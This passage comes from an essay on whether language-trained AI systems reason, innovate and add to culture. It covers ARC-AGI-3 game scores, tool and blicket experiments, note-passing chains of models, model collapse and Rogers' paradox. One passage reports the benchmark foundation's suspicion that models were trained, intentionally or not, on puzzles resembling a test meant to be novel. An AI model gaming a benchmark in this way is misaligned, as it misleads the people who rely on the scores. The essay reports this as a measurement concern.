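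The fairest comparison is therefore between 0.50 and 62.7 per cent. Even these scores may come from different conditions, because the foundation had meanwhile reworded its instructions to encourage models to carry notes forward. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* reports both this change and a score of only 1.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8, so the new wording probably explains little of the rise.

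The score also doesn't measure some kinds of efficiency, because it counts moves in the game but not the reasoning between them. The standard run cost about $26,000 for 55 games, or roughly $470 per game, while most people who solve a game need only a few minutes.

### What the scores mean for each account

Shalizi's claim that such systems do not plan is now hard to maintain, at least for Astra. A system that works out the rules and aim of an unfamiliar game, then finishes it in fewer moves than most people, is planning in any sense we can test. The more general prediction, that models do worst on what is new to them, fitted the March scores but not the September ones, unless the games were less new to Astra than they seem. Farrell and colleagues could still be right that Astra's abilities depend on an enormous stock of human work, and the games do not test whether it has goals of its own.

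According to ARC Prize, Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact symbolic models, wrote their mechanics as logical rules, and invented a shorthand to keep track of them. These models resemble the small programs that Tenenbaum's own systems write. Astra's method supports his view that a reasoner needs to build models of new situations, but weakens his case that developers should build this ability in from the start, because Astra seems to have acquired it through training. We would need similar results on tasks such as judging whether a stack will fall to know whether the unevenness has disappeared or only moved to other tasks.

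The shorthand fits the view of Lupyan et al. that symbols help a system to think. They had already noted that many tasks get easier for a model that produces words to itself before it answers. But according to TNW, Astra scored 96.7 per cent in the more generous harness even with its reasoning effort set to "none". This suggests that long deliberation was not the main reason for its success. It doesn't show that words were unnecessary, because Astra may still have written useful notes in its replies.

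The foundation's earlier results are less helpful to them. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that models with pretraining alone still do poorly on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles from 2019 that the average person solves in about 30 seconds each. Even the large amount of text available by 2026 was not enough on its own. Progress came with models that reason before they answer.

### Why success is hard to trace to language

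OpenAI attributes Astra to work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment together (OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*), so we cannot tell from its scores what it learned from text. Reinforcement learning might have given Astra an ability that text does not contain, taught it to use what it had already learned from text, or both. The second possibility is similar to Lupyan et al.'s point that the worked examples developers use after pretraining are effective only if the model has first learned from a great deal of language.

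Developers can also use reinforcement learning to train a model on the kind of problem a test is meant to present as new. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how this could happen with the older puzzles. A model generates millions of similar puzzles, solves them, checks the answers, and trains on the reasoning that worked. The foundation believes that something like this has happened, intentionally or not. When it tested Google's Gemini 3, the model's reasoning referred to the number 3 as green and 6 as magenta. The puzzles use those colours, but the prompt had not mentioned them.

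The foundation deliberately made the private set of new games different from the 25 public ones. This makes practice less useful, but it still helps because someone who has played hundreds of small grid games learns to try each key, look for a goal and watch what changes. People who play video games have had this kind of practice too, so the comparison with people is less unfair than it sounds. But it can't show whether Astra would do as well on a problem unlike any game.

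The foundation explains jagged ability differently from Tenenbaum. It argues that reasoning models do well when pretraining has covered the subject and training can check the answers exactly. Mathematics contests meet both conditions, which would explain o1's high score. But a contest for eight-year-olds meets them too, so this can't fully explain GPT-5.2's mistakes. Those might have come from the pictures that such contests often use, or from something else that adults find too easy to write about.

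The amount of text is a different problem, because models learn from far more of it than anyone could read in a lifetime. If a model acquires an ability this way, that shows the information was in the text, but not that a child could extract it from what she hears. Failures are easier to interpret, because if a model can't learn something from that much text, people probably don't learn it from language alone either.

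Tenenbaum mentions that GPT-2 can predict how the brain responds to sentences and which words slow readers down, even though it learned from far less text than its successors (but still more than a human lifetime's worth). Formal competence therefore needs much less data than today's models use. Whether the same is true of reasoning is less clear.

### Networks with and without language

Lupyan et al. say that the most direct way to find out whether language is special would be to compare networks that learn from language with networks that learn only from other data, such as images, sounds or the results of actions. Both would attempt wordless versions of the same tasks. The networks could share a basic design, since researchers have used the transformer, the design behind language models, to classify images and to simulate how chicks develop.

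If the networks without language did equally well, language would not be necessary for these abilities, though it might still be a quicker way to acquire them. Lupyan et al. predict that these networks would match animals but struggle with analogies, other people's beliefs and the wide range of skills that people pick up. That result would support their account, but it would also fit Levine's. Text, unlike video, consists of words and comes from human minds, and either difference could explain why networks learn more from it.

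Researchers could test the two explanations by training another network on things people have made or done without words, such as drawings, chess games and recordings of tool use. If it did as well as the network trained on text, what mattered would be that the data came from people. If the network trained on text still did better, words would be contributing something more.

One way to test Tenenbaum's account is to vary the order of training. One network could learn about the physical world before it encountered any language, a second could get the same data in the opposite order, and a third could get it all at once. If language amplifies an existing model of the world, the first network should gain more from each sentence than the other two. If all three ended up equally capable, it would be harder to argue that a machine needs to model the world before it learns to talk.

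Lupyan et al. cite evidence that networks trained on images represent them much more as people do when the networks also learn from language. Quanta Magazine, however, describes a hypothesis from a team at MIT that very different models, including those trained on text and those trained on images, are beginning to represent the world in similar ways because their data all reflect the same world. If that is right, a network might form much the same representations without language. But similar representations do not guarantee similar abilities, since two networks can both represent a cat as more like a dog than a car while only one of them can draw an analogy.

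Before the full release of the ARC games, the foundation published a preview with six games. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that the best AI system on these, StochasticGoose, scored 12.58 per cent. It combined reinforcement learning with the kind of network that engineers use for images. This shows that a system can make some progress on such games without learning from text, but its designers built it for the contest, and the games differed from those that Astra later played.

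Nobody can carry out the full comparison perfectly. An hour of video and a million words are hard to equate, so one network might do better only because it had more information. Language is also hard to keep out of the video, because ordinary recordings include street signs and conversations. Even if engineers removed every word, a video of a cook preparing manioc would still show a method the cook had learned partly by talking to others.

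## Whether text-trained machines add to culture or only pass it on

Copying alone doesn't make culture grow. In the toy model of accumulation, a population that adds no new items keeps what it knows if copying is perfect and gradually loses it otherwise. A language model could therefore learn everything in the written record and pass it on accurately without adding to it.

Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023), in *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation*, argue that the models of that time came close to only passing culture on. They think cultural evolution depends on a balance between imitation, which passes on what people already know, and innovation, which produces new knowledge through contact with a changing world. Imitation allows some flexibility. Someone who has reached a low shelf with a short ladder can work out that a taller ladder will reach a higher shelf. But people also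 solve problems unlike any they have met, and Yiu and colleagues doubt that a model can learn to do this from text.

Their doubt comes from how models learn. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting what people wrote, whether or not it was true. A child who thinks a block will make a toy light up can test this by putting the block on the toy. Yiu and colleagues accept that reinforcement learning systems, which act and see the results, come closer to learning this way, although the ones they tested were still very limited. Their argument therefore applies less clearly to models also trained with reinforcement learning.

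### Teapots and blickets

Yiu and colleagues compared 42 children aged 3 to 7, 30 adults and five language models on a series of problems about choosing objects. In one problem, the task is to draw a circle without a compass, using a ruler, a round-bottomed teapot or a stove. People associate the ruler with a compass, but only the teapot has a round edge to trace. In another version, the task is to pick the object that goes best with a compass, and the ruler is the right answer.

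| | Choosing the associated object | Choosing the object that works |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 84.9% | 95.7% |
| Children | 88.4% | 85.2% |
| GPT-4 | 83.3% | 75.9% |
| GPT-3.5 | 73.1% | 58.9% |
| Claude | 69.9% | 58.2% |
| FLAN-T5 | 74.8% | 45.7% |
| text-davinci-003 | 59.9% | 8.9% |

All these models date from 2023 or earlier. Guessing would pick the working object about 33 per cent of the time, so text-davinci-003 did far worse than chance, which suggests that associations misled it. GPT-4 nearly matched adults on associations but did worse than both children and adults on tools. But Gjerde, Cheung and Lagnado (2025), in *Reasoning about Affordances*, point out that GPT-4 trailed the children by less (9.3 points) than the children trailed the adults (10.5 points), and Yiu and colleagues didn't conclude that children struggle to innovate.

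The other test used a blicket detector, a machine that lights up when the right blocks ("blickets") are on it. Some machines need only one blicket, while others need a combination. Both the word and the machine are invented, so nobody can rely on what they know about lamps and switches. Four-year-olds who could play freely with the machine worked out which blocks were blickets and used them to light it up.

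Yiu and colleagues then described the children's tests and results in words to several models, including ChatGPT, PaLM and LaMDA, and asked them which blocks were blickets. The models did not find the right kind of rule. Yiu and colleagues give no percentages for this comparison. A weakness of the comparison is that the models read about tests someone else had chosen, while the children saw the results of their own.

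### Newer models on similar tests

Gjerde and colleagues wrote 20 new tool problems, each with four objects, two of which people associate with the missing tool. In their second experiment, people chose the right object 88 per cent of the time. When asked to assess each object before choosing, GPT-4o, a 2024 model, scored 86 per cent and GPT-3.5 scored 52 per cent.

The models' explanations show what changed between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. In one problem, the only good way to carry water without a glass was to use a swimming cap. GPT-3.5 nearly always rejected the cap, sometimes because swimming caps keep water out. GPT-4o chose it every time, with the explanation that a waterproof cap holds water when turned upside down. Both models did very badly on a problem about cutting a cucumber into cubes with a ruler, which 80 per cent of people solved. Their explanation was that a ruler isn't sharp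 enough. Gjerde and colleagues suggest that people may need to handle such objects to learn that a thin, hard edge can cut soft food without being sharp. This fits the earlier evidence that text contains little information about what people do with their bodies.

*CreativityBench* (Qian, Ha and colleagues, 2026) sets a harder test. A model has to name an object that would do a given job, the part of it that matters, and the physical property that makes it work. For example, a key can open a sealed box because it has a rigid, sharp tip. The ten models tested often picked a plausible object, but their performance fell by more than 60 per cent when they also had to get the part and the property right. The GPT-5 models, which are strong at logical reasoning, did worse at finding new uses than the smaller Qwen3-32B.

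These results are a good reason not to treat the tool problem as solved, but the size of the drop may be misleading. Qian and colleagues used language models to help build their list of objects and uses. The list has about 4,000 objects and 150,000 uses, but it can't include everything that would work, so a model could lose points for a good answer that isn't on it.

In a follow-up to the blicket test, *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (Samiei, Yiu and colleagues, including Gopnik, 2026) let 102 adults and six models choose their own tests. Two of four objects controlled the machine. Under an "or" rule either one was enough, and under an "and" rule both had to be present. The table shows how often each learner identified both the objects and the rule.

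| | "Or" rule | "And" rule |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 24 of 24 (100%) | 22 of 24 (92%) |
| Adults | 48 of 51 (94%) | 34 of 51 (67%) |
| GPT-5 mini | 23 of 24 (96%) | 15 of 24 (63%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19 of 24 (79%) | 10 of 24 (42%) |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 24 of 24 (100%) | 8 of 24 (33%) |
| o4-mini | 18 of 24 (75%) | 6 of 24 (25%) |
| DeepSeek Chat | 11 of 24 (46%) | 1 of 24 (4%) |

The "and" rule is harder partly because the obvious strategy, testing the four objects one at a time, works badly for it. That strategy solves an "or" machine in four tests, because each of the two working objects lights it alone. On an "and" machine, all four tests fail, and the learner then has six pairs to try, which takes 3.5 more tests on average, or 7.5 in total. It is quicker to start with all four objects and remove each in turn. Five tests are then enough, because the light goes out only when a necessary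 object is missing. On average, people used 6.4 tests for "or" machines and 9.6 for "and" machines.

Samiei and colleagues stress that even strong models fell short of the best people on the "and" rule, but this comparison is unfair to the models because the "best people" were defined as those who got everything right. GPT-5 did better than the average adult, and in its successful attempts it used about as many tests as people did (10.4, against 11.2). Its score is less certain than 24 attempts would suggest, because they covered only six different machines. GPT-5 may also have been trained on text about blicket experiments. Yiu and colleagues had already found that some models cited the team's own published papers in their answers.

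The same experiment supports the objection to the earlier test, because people learned best when the results answered the questions they had in mind. Another group of adults watched tests that someone else had chosen, much as the models in 2023 had read about tests chosen by children. With the "and" rule, only 45 per cent of this group identified the right objects, compared with 69 per cent of those who chose their own tests. A third group proposed tests but were shown the results of other people's tests instead, and only 12 per cent succeeded.

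No children took part, so children and recent models still haven't been compared on this task. When they can only watch, adults are usually worse than young children at noticing "and" rules. *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026) describes a 2025 study in which models showed the same bias as adults. The models may have learned this bias from text, most of which adults wrote, but nobody has shown this.

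In at least one careful experiment, GPT-4o and GPT-5 found unfamiliar uses and causes about as well as adults did. This and other newer results undermine the claim that models trained on text can't do either. But using a swimming cap to hold water is new only to whoever is solving the problem, and to add to culture, a machine has to find something that people didn't already know.

### How inherited knowledge can guide invention

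Yiu and colleagues treat imitation and innovation as distinct and sometimes opposed. Inherited knowledge could also help people invent, because they can use it to judge which ideas are worth trying. Yaman, Tian and Lindström (2025) studied this in *Semantic knowledge guides innovation and drives cultural evolution*, using a game in which players combine simple items, such as a stone and a branch, to make new ones, such as an axe. Players can then use each new item in later combinations.

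Players may combine up to three items at a time and use the same one twice. This gives 83 combinations of six items, 285 of ten and 1,770 of twenty. Few produce anything, so a player who tries them at random progresses more slowly as the collection grows. Knowing what stones and branches are for lets a player ignore most of the combinations.

Yaman and colleagues first simulated this. Their artificial players start with six items and know nothing about them. Each player has a small neural network that represents each item as a list of numbers and adjusts those numbers according to which other items it has combined with successfully. If red paint and blue paint combine with other items in similar ways, their numbers become similar. A player who then finds that red paint works on a log becomes more likely to try blue paint on one. Yaman and colleagues call what the network learns semantic knowledge,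 or knowledge of how concepts relate to their properties and uses.

Players could also copy recipes from the most successful player. When a player died, its replacement inherited a parent's semantic knowledge but had to find or copy every item again. Populations with both semantic knowledge and copying discovered about twice as many different items as those that only copied. Each copied recipe gave the network another example to learn from, and the network then suggested better combinations to try.

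In the experiment, 1,243 people played the game alone or in groups of six. Some saw pictures of real objects and the rest saw abstract symbols, but the recipes were the same. Groups that saw pictures discovered about 1.7 times as many different items as groups that saw symbols (a coefficient of 0.55 on a logarithmic scale). People who played alone with symbols did no better than a program that combined items at random.

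Their choices show how the knowledge helped. With real objects, people tried fewer different combinations. They tended to put together things with different roles, as an axe needs both a blade and a handle. When something worked, they next tried something similar in meaning.

Two features of the game may exaggerate the effect. Its designers chose recipes that make sense to people, so ordinary knowledge was bound to help. If a stone and a branch had made a fish, the same knowledge would have misled people, as the idea of phlogiston misled chemists. Symbols are also harder to name than stones, and people learn more slowly about things they can't easily name. Some of the symbol group's difficulty may have been in remembering what they had already tried.

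The simulation still weakens the contrast between imitation and innovation. Its players learn about an item from the other items it appears with, much as word embeddings represent a word by the words around it. Yiu and colleagues had argued that such patterns are not enough to discover new tools, but in this game they are, provided players can try combinations and see whether they work. The written record gives a language model far more knowledge of this kind than any simulated player had, so it may instead lack the chance to test its ideas.

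### Chains of language models

Even a model that discovers something adds little to culture if the discovery is lost when the conversation ends. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026) adapted the experiment by Tessler and colleagues, in which people left messages about a video game for the next player. Liu built 56 small text-based worlds with hidden rules. One has two dials, two buttons and four lamps, and the player has to discover that two of the lamps show where to set the dials. Invented names prevent a model from recognising anything it has read about.

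In each chain, eight copies of a model played one life each. Each copy read a note of at most 300 characters from the one before and wrote a new note for the next. The layout changed every time, so only general rules were worth passing on. Players scored from 0 to 5 depending on how far they got. GPT-6 Astra averaged 2.21 without help and 4.12 in the second half of a chain. Its copies had worked out rules that nobody had told them and passed on enough of them for later players to do much better.

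That meets Mesoudi and Thornton's four conditions for cumulative culture, but not the stricter definition, because a single copy of Astra that played all eight lives and remembered them averaged 4.57. All six models Liu tested learned less in a chain than alone. For most of them, the eighth player in a chain did about as well as a lone player in its fourth life. The human chains in Tessler's experiment roughly kept up with people who played alone, but those players did not face a new layout each time. Nobody has tested people in Liu's worlds.

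To find out where the knowledge went, Liu changed what the players could read. These are the scores for GPT-6.1 Sol in the ten worlds where its chains lost the most:

| Condition | Average score |
|---|---|
| One player remembers everything (*M*) | 4.24 |
| New players read the full record of earlier lives (*F*) | 4.29 |
| New players read a short note based on the full record (*C*) | 3.47 |
| New players read a short note based on the last note and one life (*R*) | 1.65 |

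The total loss is the sum of three parts:

*M* − *R* = (*M* − *F*) + (*F* − *C*) + (*C* − *R*)

The left-hand side is 2.59 points. Replacing the player accounts for almost none of this (−0.05), shortening the record to 300 characters accounts for 0.82, and writing each note from the previous note accounts for 1.82, or 70 per cent. Liu could state all the rules of each world in 300 characters, so space was not the main problem. Some rules become clear only when someone compares several lives. A player who has seen one life doesn't know which details will matter and leaves them out of the note, so later players can't make the comparison.

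Liu also checked the notes against the true rules. If one of GPT-6.1 Sol's notes stated a fact correctly, the next note did so 89 per cent of the time. If a fact was missing, the next note added it only 14 per cent of the time. As in the toy model, we can use these rates to estimate where the share of facts in the notes will level off. It stops changing when 11 per cent of the facts present is the same number of facts as 14 per cent of those missing, which happens at 0.14/(0.14 + 0.11), or 56 per cent. The actual notes levelled off at about 50 per cent. Doubling the rate of discovery to 28 per cent would raise the estimate to 72 per cent.

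Errors were rare, but 60 per cent of wrong statements survived into the next note, and the next writer corrected only 16 per cent. It made little difference when Liu told the writers to revise the old note or to list what they had confirmed and ruled out. Keeping the full record for the next writer helped much more. Human societies did something similar when they began to write, which let readers return to old observations that their authors hadn't understood.

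*GLOSSOGEN* (Stengel-Eskin, Sander and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can create and pass on a language. Two models had to save a sick alien. One could see and treat its symptoms, and the other had the instructions. Each character they sent took one second. When they had only 150 seconds and could discuss their performance between rounds, strong models such as Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 moved from English to a compact code. Its words had separate parts, much like the words in Kirby's chains, and the models could use these parts to build and understand new words.

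The weaker models Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3 70B did not develop a language even under these conditions. But a new model that replaced one of the pair could learn the existing language from a record of messages and actions, without seeing the discussions in which the others had agreed on what the words meant. Weaker models could do this too. New models also asked what words meant, especially words they couldn't break into parts.

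The weaker models are like a child who learns "seven" but could never have invented it. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues conclude that current models have the potential for cumulative cultural evolution, which they say only humans had shown before. "Potential" is the right word because newcomers who learn a language preserve what others made, but cumulative culture also needs newcomers who improve it. The languages also began differently. People in Kirby's chains produced structure without intending to, whereas these models needed a chance to discuss and agree on it.

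### Claimed discoveries

The designers of games and invented worlds already know the answers these contain. A clearer test of whether machines add to culture is whether they discover things nobody knew. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model (*Sharing AI progress in mathematics*). Many include proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI warns that results without such proofs could contain errors (TNW, *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*).

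A Lean proof is strong evidence that a theorem is true, and it doesn't require trusting the model or the company. People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the claim in the manuscript, that the theorem is new and that it is worth knowing. Mathematicians have barely had time to begin these checks. If even a few dozen of the results turn out to be correct and new, it will be hard to maintain that such systems only pass on what people have written. The systems would still depend heavily on the work of earlier mathematicians, as human mathematicians do.

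Credit for discoveries is harder to assign in biology. In September 2026, Reuters reported Anthropic's claim that its model Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system (*Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*). The New York Times then reported that a group in Copenhagen said it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude (*Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*).

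If the group is right, Claude may have contributed something, but part of the apparent discovery was existing knowledge that it passed on. Separating the two would require comparing the information the researchers gave the model with its output, and then checking which of its suggestions held up in the laboratory. The enzyme is therefore much weaker evidence of machine innovation than a proof that anyone can check.

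### When trial and error can replace culture

Some machines have made discoveries with almost no help from the written record. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself. Its developers gave it the rules but no human games, and it became stronger than the best earlier programs. It played well without centuries of opening books and commentary, although people had invented the games and the learning method.

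Such games suit trial and error because a program can play millions of them quickly and each one ends with a known result. A cook preparing manioc has neither advantage. Suppose the recipe has six steps that the cook could include or leave out, which makes 64 versions, and only one is both safe and worth the effort. If it takes ten years to learn whether a version is harmful, someone who tests them one after another will need 32.5 trials on average, or 325 years. A program that could simulate each version accurately in a second would need about half a minute.

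Nobody has such a simulation for most of what people know about food, medicine or raising children. Where trials are slow, dangerous or hard to judge, a learner needs to inherit the results of other people's trials. Inherited knowledge can also help when trials are easy to run, as in the game by Yaman and colleagues, because the number of possible combinations soon becomes too large to search blindly.

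Mathematics with a proof checker falls between these cases. Checking a proof is quick and gives a clear result, but the number of possible proofs is vast, and training on earlier mathematics can narrow a model's search somewhat. This combination of inherited knowledge and a reliable test may explain why mathematics has produced more convincing claims than biology, where a laboratory test can take months.

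### What people learn from machines

A machine's discovery becomes part of human culture only if people take it up. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* (Brinkmann, Gezerli and colleagues, 2022) describes a famous move that the program AlphaGo made against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. AlphaGo had calculated that a person would play it only one time in 10,000. The paper also cites an analysis of 300 years of Go, which found that players' moves became much more like those of a similar program after such programs became publicly available in 2017.

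Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, used a Go program to judge more than 5.8 million moves by professionals between 1950 and 2021. The professionals played better after such programs appeared. They also made more previously unrecorded moves, and the quality of those moves improved. This suggests that they did more than memorise the programs' moves, although a program of the same kind also judged which moves were good.

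In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues searched AlphaZero's network for chess ideas that were missing from human games and turned them into puzzles for four grandmasters. After studying AlphaZero's solutions, all four did better on new puzzles based on the same ideas. With only four players, it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from ordinary practice, but the result suggests that experts can learn from a system that was never designed to teach.

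Brinkmann and colleagues tested whether such knowledge would survive being copied from person to person. Their 177 participants looked for a good route through a network of six points. A route had eight moves, each worth −100, −20, 20 or 140 points. People in this kind of task tend to stop considering a route once it involves a large loss. Brinkmann and colleagues describe how someone values a move like this:

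*Q* = *R* + (1 − γ) × (value of the best continuation)

*Q* is how good the move seems, *R* is its immediate payoff, and γ is how heavily the person discounts what comes next. In a pilot study, γ was about 0.45 after a loss of 100 and 0.20 after anything else. Suppose one route yields −100, 140 and 140, totaling 180, and another yields 20 three times, totaling 60. To a person with these values, the first route seems worth −100 + 0.55 × (140 + 0.8 × 140), or about 39, and the second about 49, so the person will tend to choose the second route even though its total is lower.

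The researchers gave an algorithm the opposite bias, with γ at 0.05 after a large loss and 0.5 otherwise. It assigns the same routes values of about 100 and 35 and chooses the better one. They tuned it to do about as well overall as a person, so that any benefit would come from its different approach. In half of 1,600 chains, the algorithm replaced the second of eight players. Each later player saw the previous player's route and its score, without knowing whether they came from a person or a program.

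The player right after the algorithm did better than people at the same stage of all-human chains, but later players soon lost the advantage. They copied a solution less accurately when it began with the kind of loss that people avoid. The routes drifted back towards what the players already preferred, as we would expect from the theory of iterated learning.

The Go players' improvement lasted longer, but their situation was very different. Participants in the experiment had 15 seconds to enter a route through a network they would never see again. Professional players can study a single opening for weeks, using a program to see what follows each reply, so they can learn why an unattractive move works. They can also consult the program again when they start to forget.

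## What happens when machine-written text joins the record

Unlike the Go players, a language model that learns from an earlier model's text may have no better source to learn from. Developers collect much of their training text from the web, where people now publish text that models wrote, so new models learn partly from old ones. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) describes two stages of the resulting model collapse. In early collapse, a model loses rare content. In late collapse, its output varies much less than the original text and barely resembles it.

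### How rare items disappear

Suppose a word makes up 1 in 1,000 words of human writing, and a model learns from a sample of 1,000 words. Each word in the sample has a 0.999 chance of being a different word, so the chance that the rare word is missing is 0.999^1,000, or about 37 per cent. If it is missing, a model that knows only the words it has seen will never write it, and the next model, learning from the first one's text, can't learn it either.

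Samples that contain the word too often balance those that leave it out, so its average frequency stays the same. But a word that has become rarer by chance can recover only if it hasn't vanished, so losses build up. The table shows the approximate chance that a word has vanished if each model learns from 1,000 words written by the previous model.

| Frequency in human text | After 1 generation | After 5 | After 12 |
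|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 37% | 73% | 86% |
| 5 in 1,000 | 1% | 21% | 48% |
| 20 in 1,000 | Almost 0% | 0.2% | 5% |

If this went on for long enough, chance would remove every word but one. Other kinds of loss take much longer. If each model learned the average and variance of people's heights from 1,000 numbers that the previous model generated, the variance would typically take about 690 generations to halve. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) likewise concludes that forgetting is slow for simple distributions with many samples.

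Real models make other errors too. A model may be too simple for its data, like a single bell curve fitted to two separate groups, or its training may not find the best fit. *ForTIFAI* (2025) adds that common methods of generating text favour likely sequences. With these methods, even a perfect model would write typical sentences more often than people do, and the next model would learn from that skewed text.

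Shumailov and colleagues tested repeated training on Wikipedia text with OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta. They measured perplexity, which expresses the average penalty from pretraining as a number of equally likely options. A model with a perplexity of 20 is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 such options. Perplexity rose from 20 to 28 when later models learned only from generated text, but only slightly when the researchers kept 10 per cent of the original data. Their method of generating text favoured likely sequences, which probably made the increase larger, but they also used human passages as prompts in every generation, which probably made it smaller.

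### Two books and twelve generations

Le (2026), in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, used trigram models, which predict each word mostly from the two before it and are simple enough that what they lost can be counted. Le trained one series of models on Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* and another on Melville's *Moby-Dick*. Each model learned from 30,000 words and punctuation marks, and after the first generation, the previous model generated some or all of these. The table shows the results after 12 generations. "Rare" words are those outside the 1,000 most common in the book.

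| Training text after the first generation | Rare words kept (Darwin, Melville) | Growth in perplexity on human text (Darwin, Melville) |
|---|---|---|
| All from the previous model | 20%, 18% | 7.7 times, 4.1 times |
| 10% fresh human text | 49%, 47% | 2.8 times, 2.1 times |
| 30% fresh human text | 75%, 73% | 1.6 times, 1.4 times |
| 50% fresh human text | 86%, 87% | 1.3 times, 1.2 times |
| All earlier text kept | 100%, 100% | 1.3 times, 1.4 times |

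Without fresh text, the models lost about four in five rare words. The last Darwin model wrote fragments such as "struggle of the on that may inheritable detected i hybrids, kept." Every amount of fresh text that Le tried stopped the decline, though at different levels.

With ten per cent fresh text, the models kept 49 per cent of Darwin's rare words, although the fresh text alone would contain only 15 per cent of them. The difference arises because copying preserves some of the words that earlier batches supplied. If copying preserves about 82 per cent of the rare words still present that the fresh text misses, the share settles at 49 per cent, since 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.82 × 0.49 is about 0.49. This is the toy model of accumulation again, with fresh text in place of invention. The 82 per cent is an average, and a word that appears ten times is much more likely to survive copying than one that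 appears once.

Using random sampling alone, Le could predict the share of rare words that trigram models kept to within 3 percentage points. This is good evidence that the table's simple mechanism explains the loss in those models. It explains less in a pretrained model. Le also trained OPT-125m on its own output for ten generations, starting each time from Meta's original weights. The model kept 59 per cent of the rare words, while sampling alone predicted 33 per cent. The original weights probably restored some of the lost words.

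All these models are very small. The largest that Le trained, OPT-125m, has 125 million weights. Completely replacing human text is also unrealistic, because old books and web pages don't disappear when a model writes new ones. *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (2026) cites several studies in which keeping all earlier data, real and generated, prevented complete collapse. The experiments are therefore better evidence of how loss happens than of how much current models will lose.

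People have lost and recovered knowledge in a similar way. *The cultural niche* (Boyd, Richerson and Henrich, 2011) describes how an epidemic in the 1820s killed the older, more knowledgeable members of the Polar Inuit in north-west Greenland. The survivors remembered that kayaks and bows existed but could not make them, which shows that a word can outlast the know-how it once went with. About 40 years later, Inuit from Baffin Island arrived and showed them how to make both. At first the new kayaks resembled the wide ones from Baffin Island rather than the slim ones of West Greenland, because the survivors had learned the outsiders' version of the skill.

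### What larger models lose first

Random sampling explains why rare things disappear, but not what replaces them. To explain that, Guo and colleagues used iterated learning, which predicts that a chain drifts towards what its learners expect. They trained LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B, each with about 7 billion weights, for ten generations. Each generation produced 50,000 passages, and the next was a fresh copy of the original model trained on those passages.

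Sentence patterns that depend on context, such as rhetorical questions and "it was Ann who called", disappeared first. These patterns lasted 4.2 generations on average, compared with 8.7 for basic patterns such as subject, verb and object. Irregular verbs became regular, as they often do in human languages. The models were writing "wringed" for "wrung" by the third generation, but still used "went" correctly 94 per cent of the time in the tenth.

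Surprisingly, the language became more systematic before it got worse. Guo and colleagues found that the correlation between sentences' similarity in meaning and their similarity in grammatical form rose from 0.41 to 0.47 by the third generation of LLaMA-2, then fell to 0.31 by the tenth. It also rose and then fell when they started with artificially regular text, so tidying up irregularities can't fully explain the early rise.

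In another condition, a larger model scored each passage by whether readers could answer questions from it, whether it was consistent and whether it could be summarised accurately. When only the best 70 per cent of passages were passed on to the next generation, the correlation in the tenth generation was 0.48. Keeping a random 70 per cent gave 0.33, about the same as keeping everything. Guo and colleagues compare the scoring to the need to communicate, which kept languages expressive in Kirby's experiments. That may be right, but the larger model had learned from a great deal of human text, so it could have helped just by removing bad passages, without acting as a listener.

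Another of their measures is less convincing as evidence of loss. In most languages, a word's frequency is roughly proportional to 1/*r*^α, where *r* is its rank from most to least common, so a lower α makes the distribution more even. Guo and colleagues found that α fell from 1.07 to 0.82 and took this as a sign that rare words were vanishing. But that change would raise the frequency of the hundredth most common word from 1/138 to 1/44 of the frequency of the most common one.

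*Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks* reports that simple networks, each trained on the previous one's output, can settle on well-structured data instead of degrading. This may not carry over to language models, which are far more complicated.

If rare content disappears first, the harm will be uneven. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) cites an argument that marginalised communities and languages with little text may be harmed earlier and more severely. Much of the written record about the Tukanoans or the Pirahã would count as rare content.

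### Rogers' paradox

Even a perfect copy can be wrong if the world has changed since someone made the original. Rogers (1988) explored this in *Does Biology Constrain Culture?* with an imaginary species, the snerdwump. Some snerdwumps learn about their environment for themselves, which takes effort. Others avoid that effort by copying a member of the previous generation.

Suppose that knowing the right behaviour is worth 1, learning it costs 0.3, and the right behaviour changes in 5 per cent of generations. Learners are always right, so they end up with 0.7. If *h* is the share of learners, then the chance *a* that a copier is right is:

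*a* = 0.95 × [*h* + (1 − *h*)*a*]

The bracket is the chance that the snerdwump it copied was right, either as a learner or as a successful copier. The 0.95 is the chance that nothing has changed since. Solving for *a* gives 0.95*h*/[1 − 0.95(1 − *h*)]. This is also the copier's average payoff, because nothing is subtracted for copying.

| Share who learn for themselves | Learner's payoff | Copier's payoff |
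|---|---|---|
| Nearly all | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| 50% | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| 20% | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| 12.3% | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 5% | 0.70 | 0.49 |

The first copiers do very well because nearly everyone they copy has checked the world recently. Copying therefore spreads, but as it does, more copiers copy other copiers, and their information gets older. Copying stops spreading when only about 12 per cent still learn for themselves. Everyone then gets a payoff of 0.7, the same as if nobody had ever copied, a result known as Rogers' paradox.

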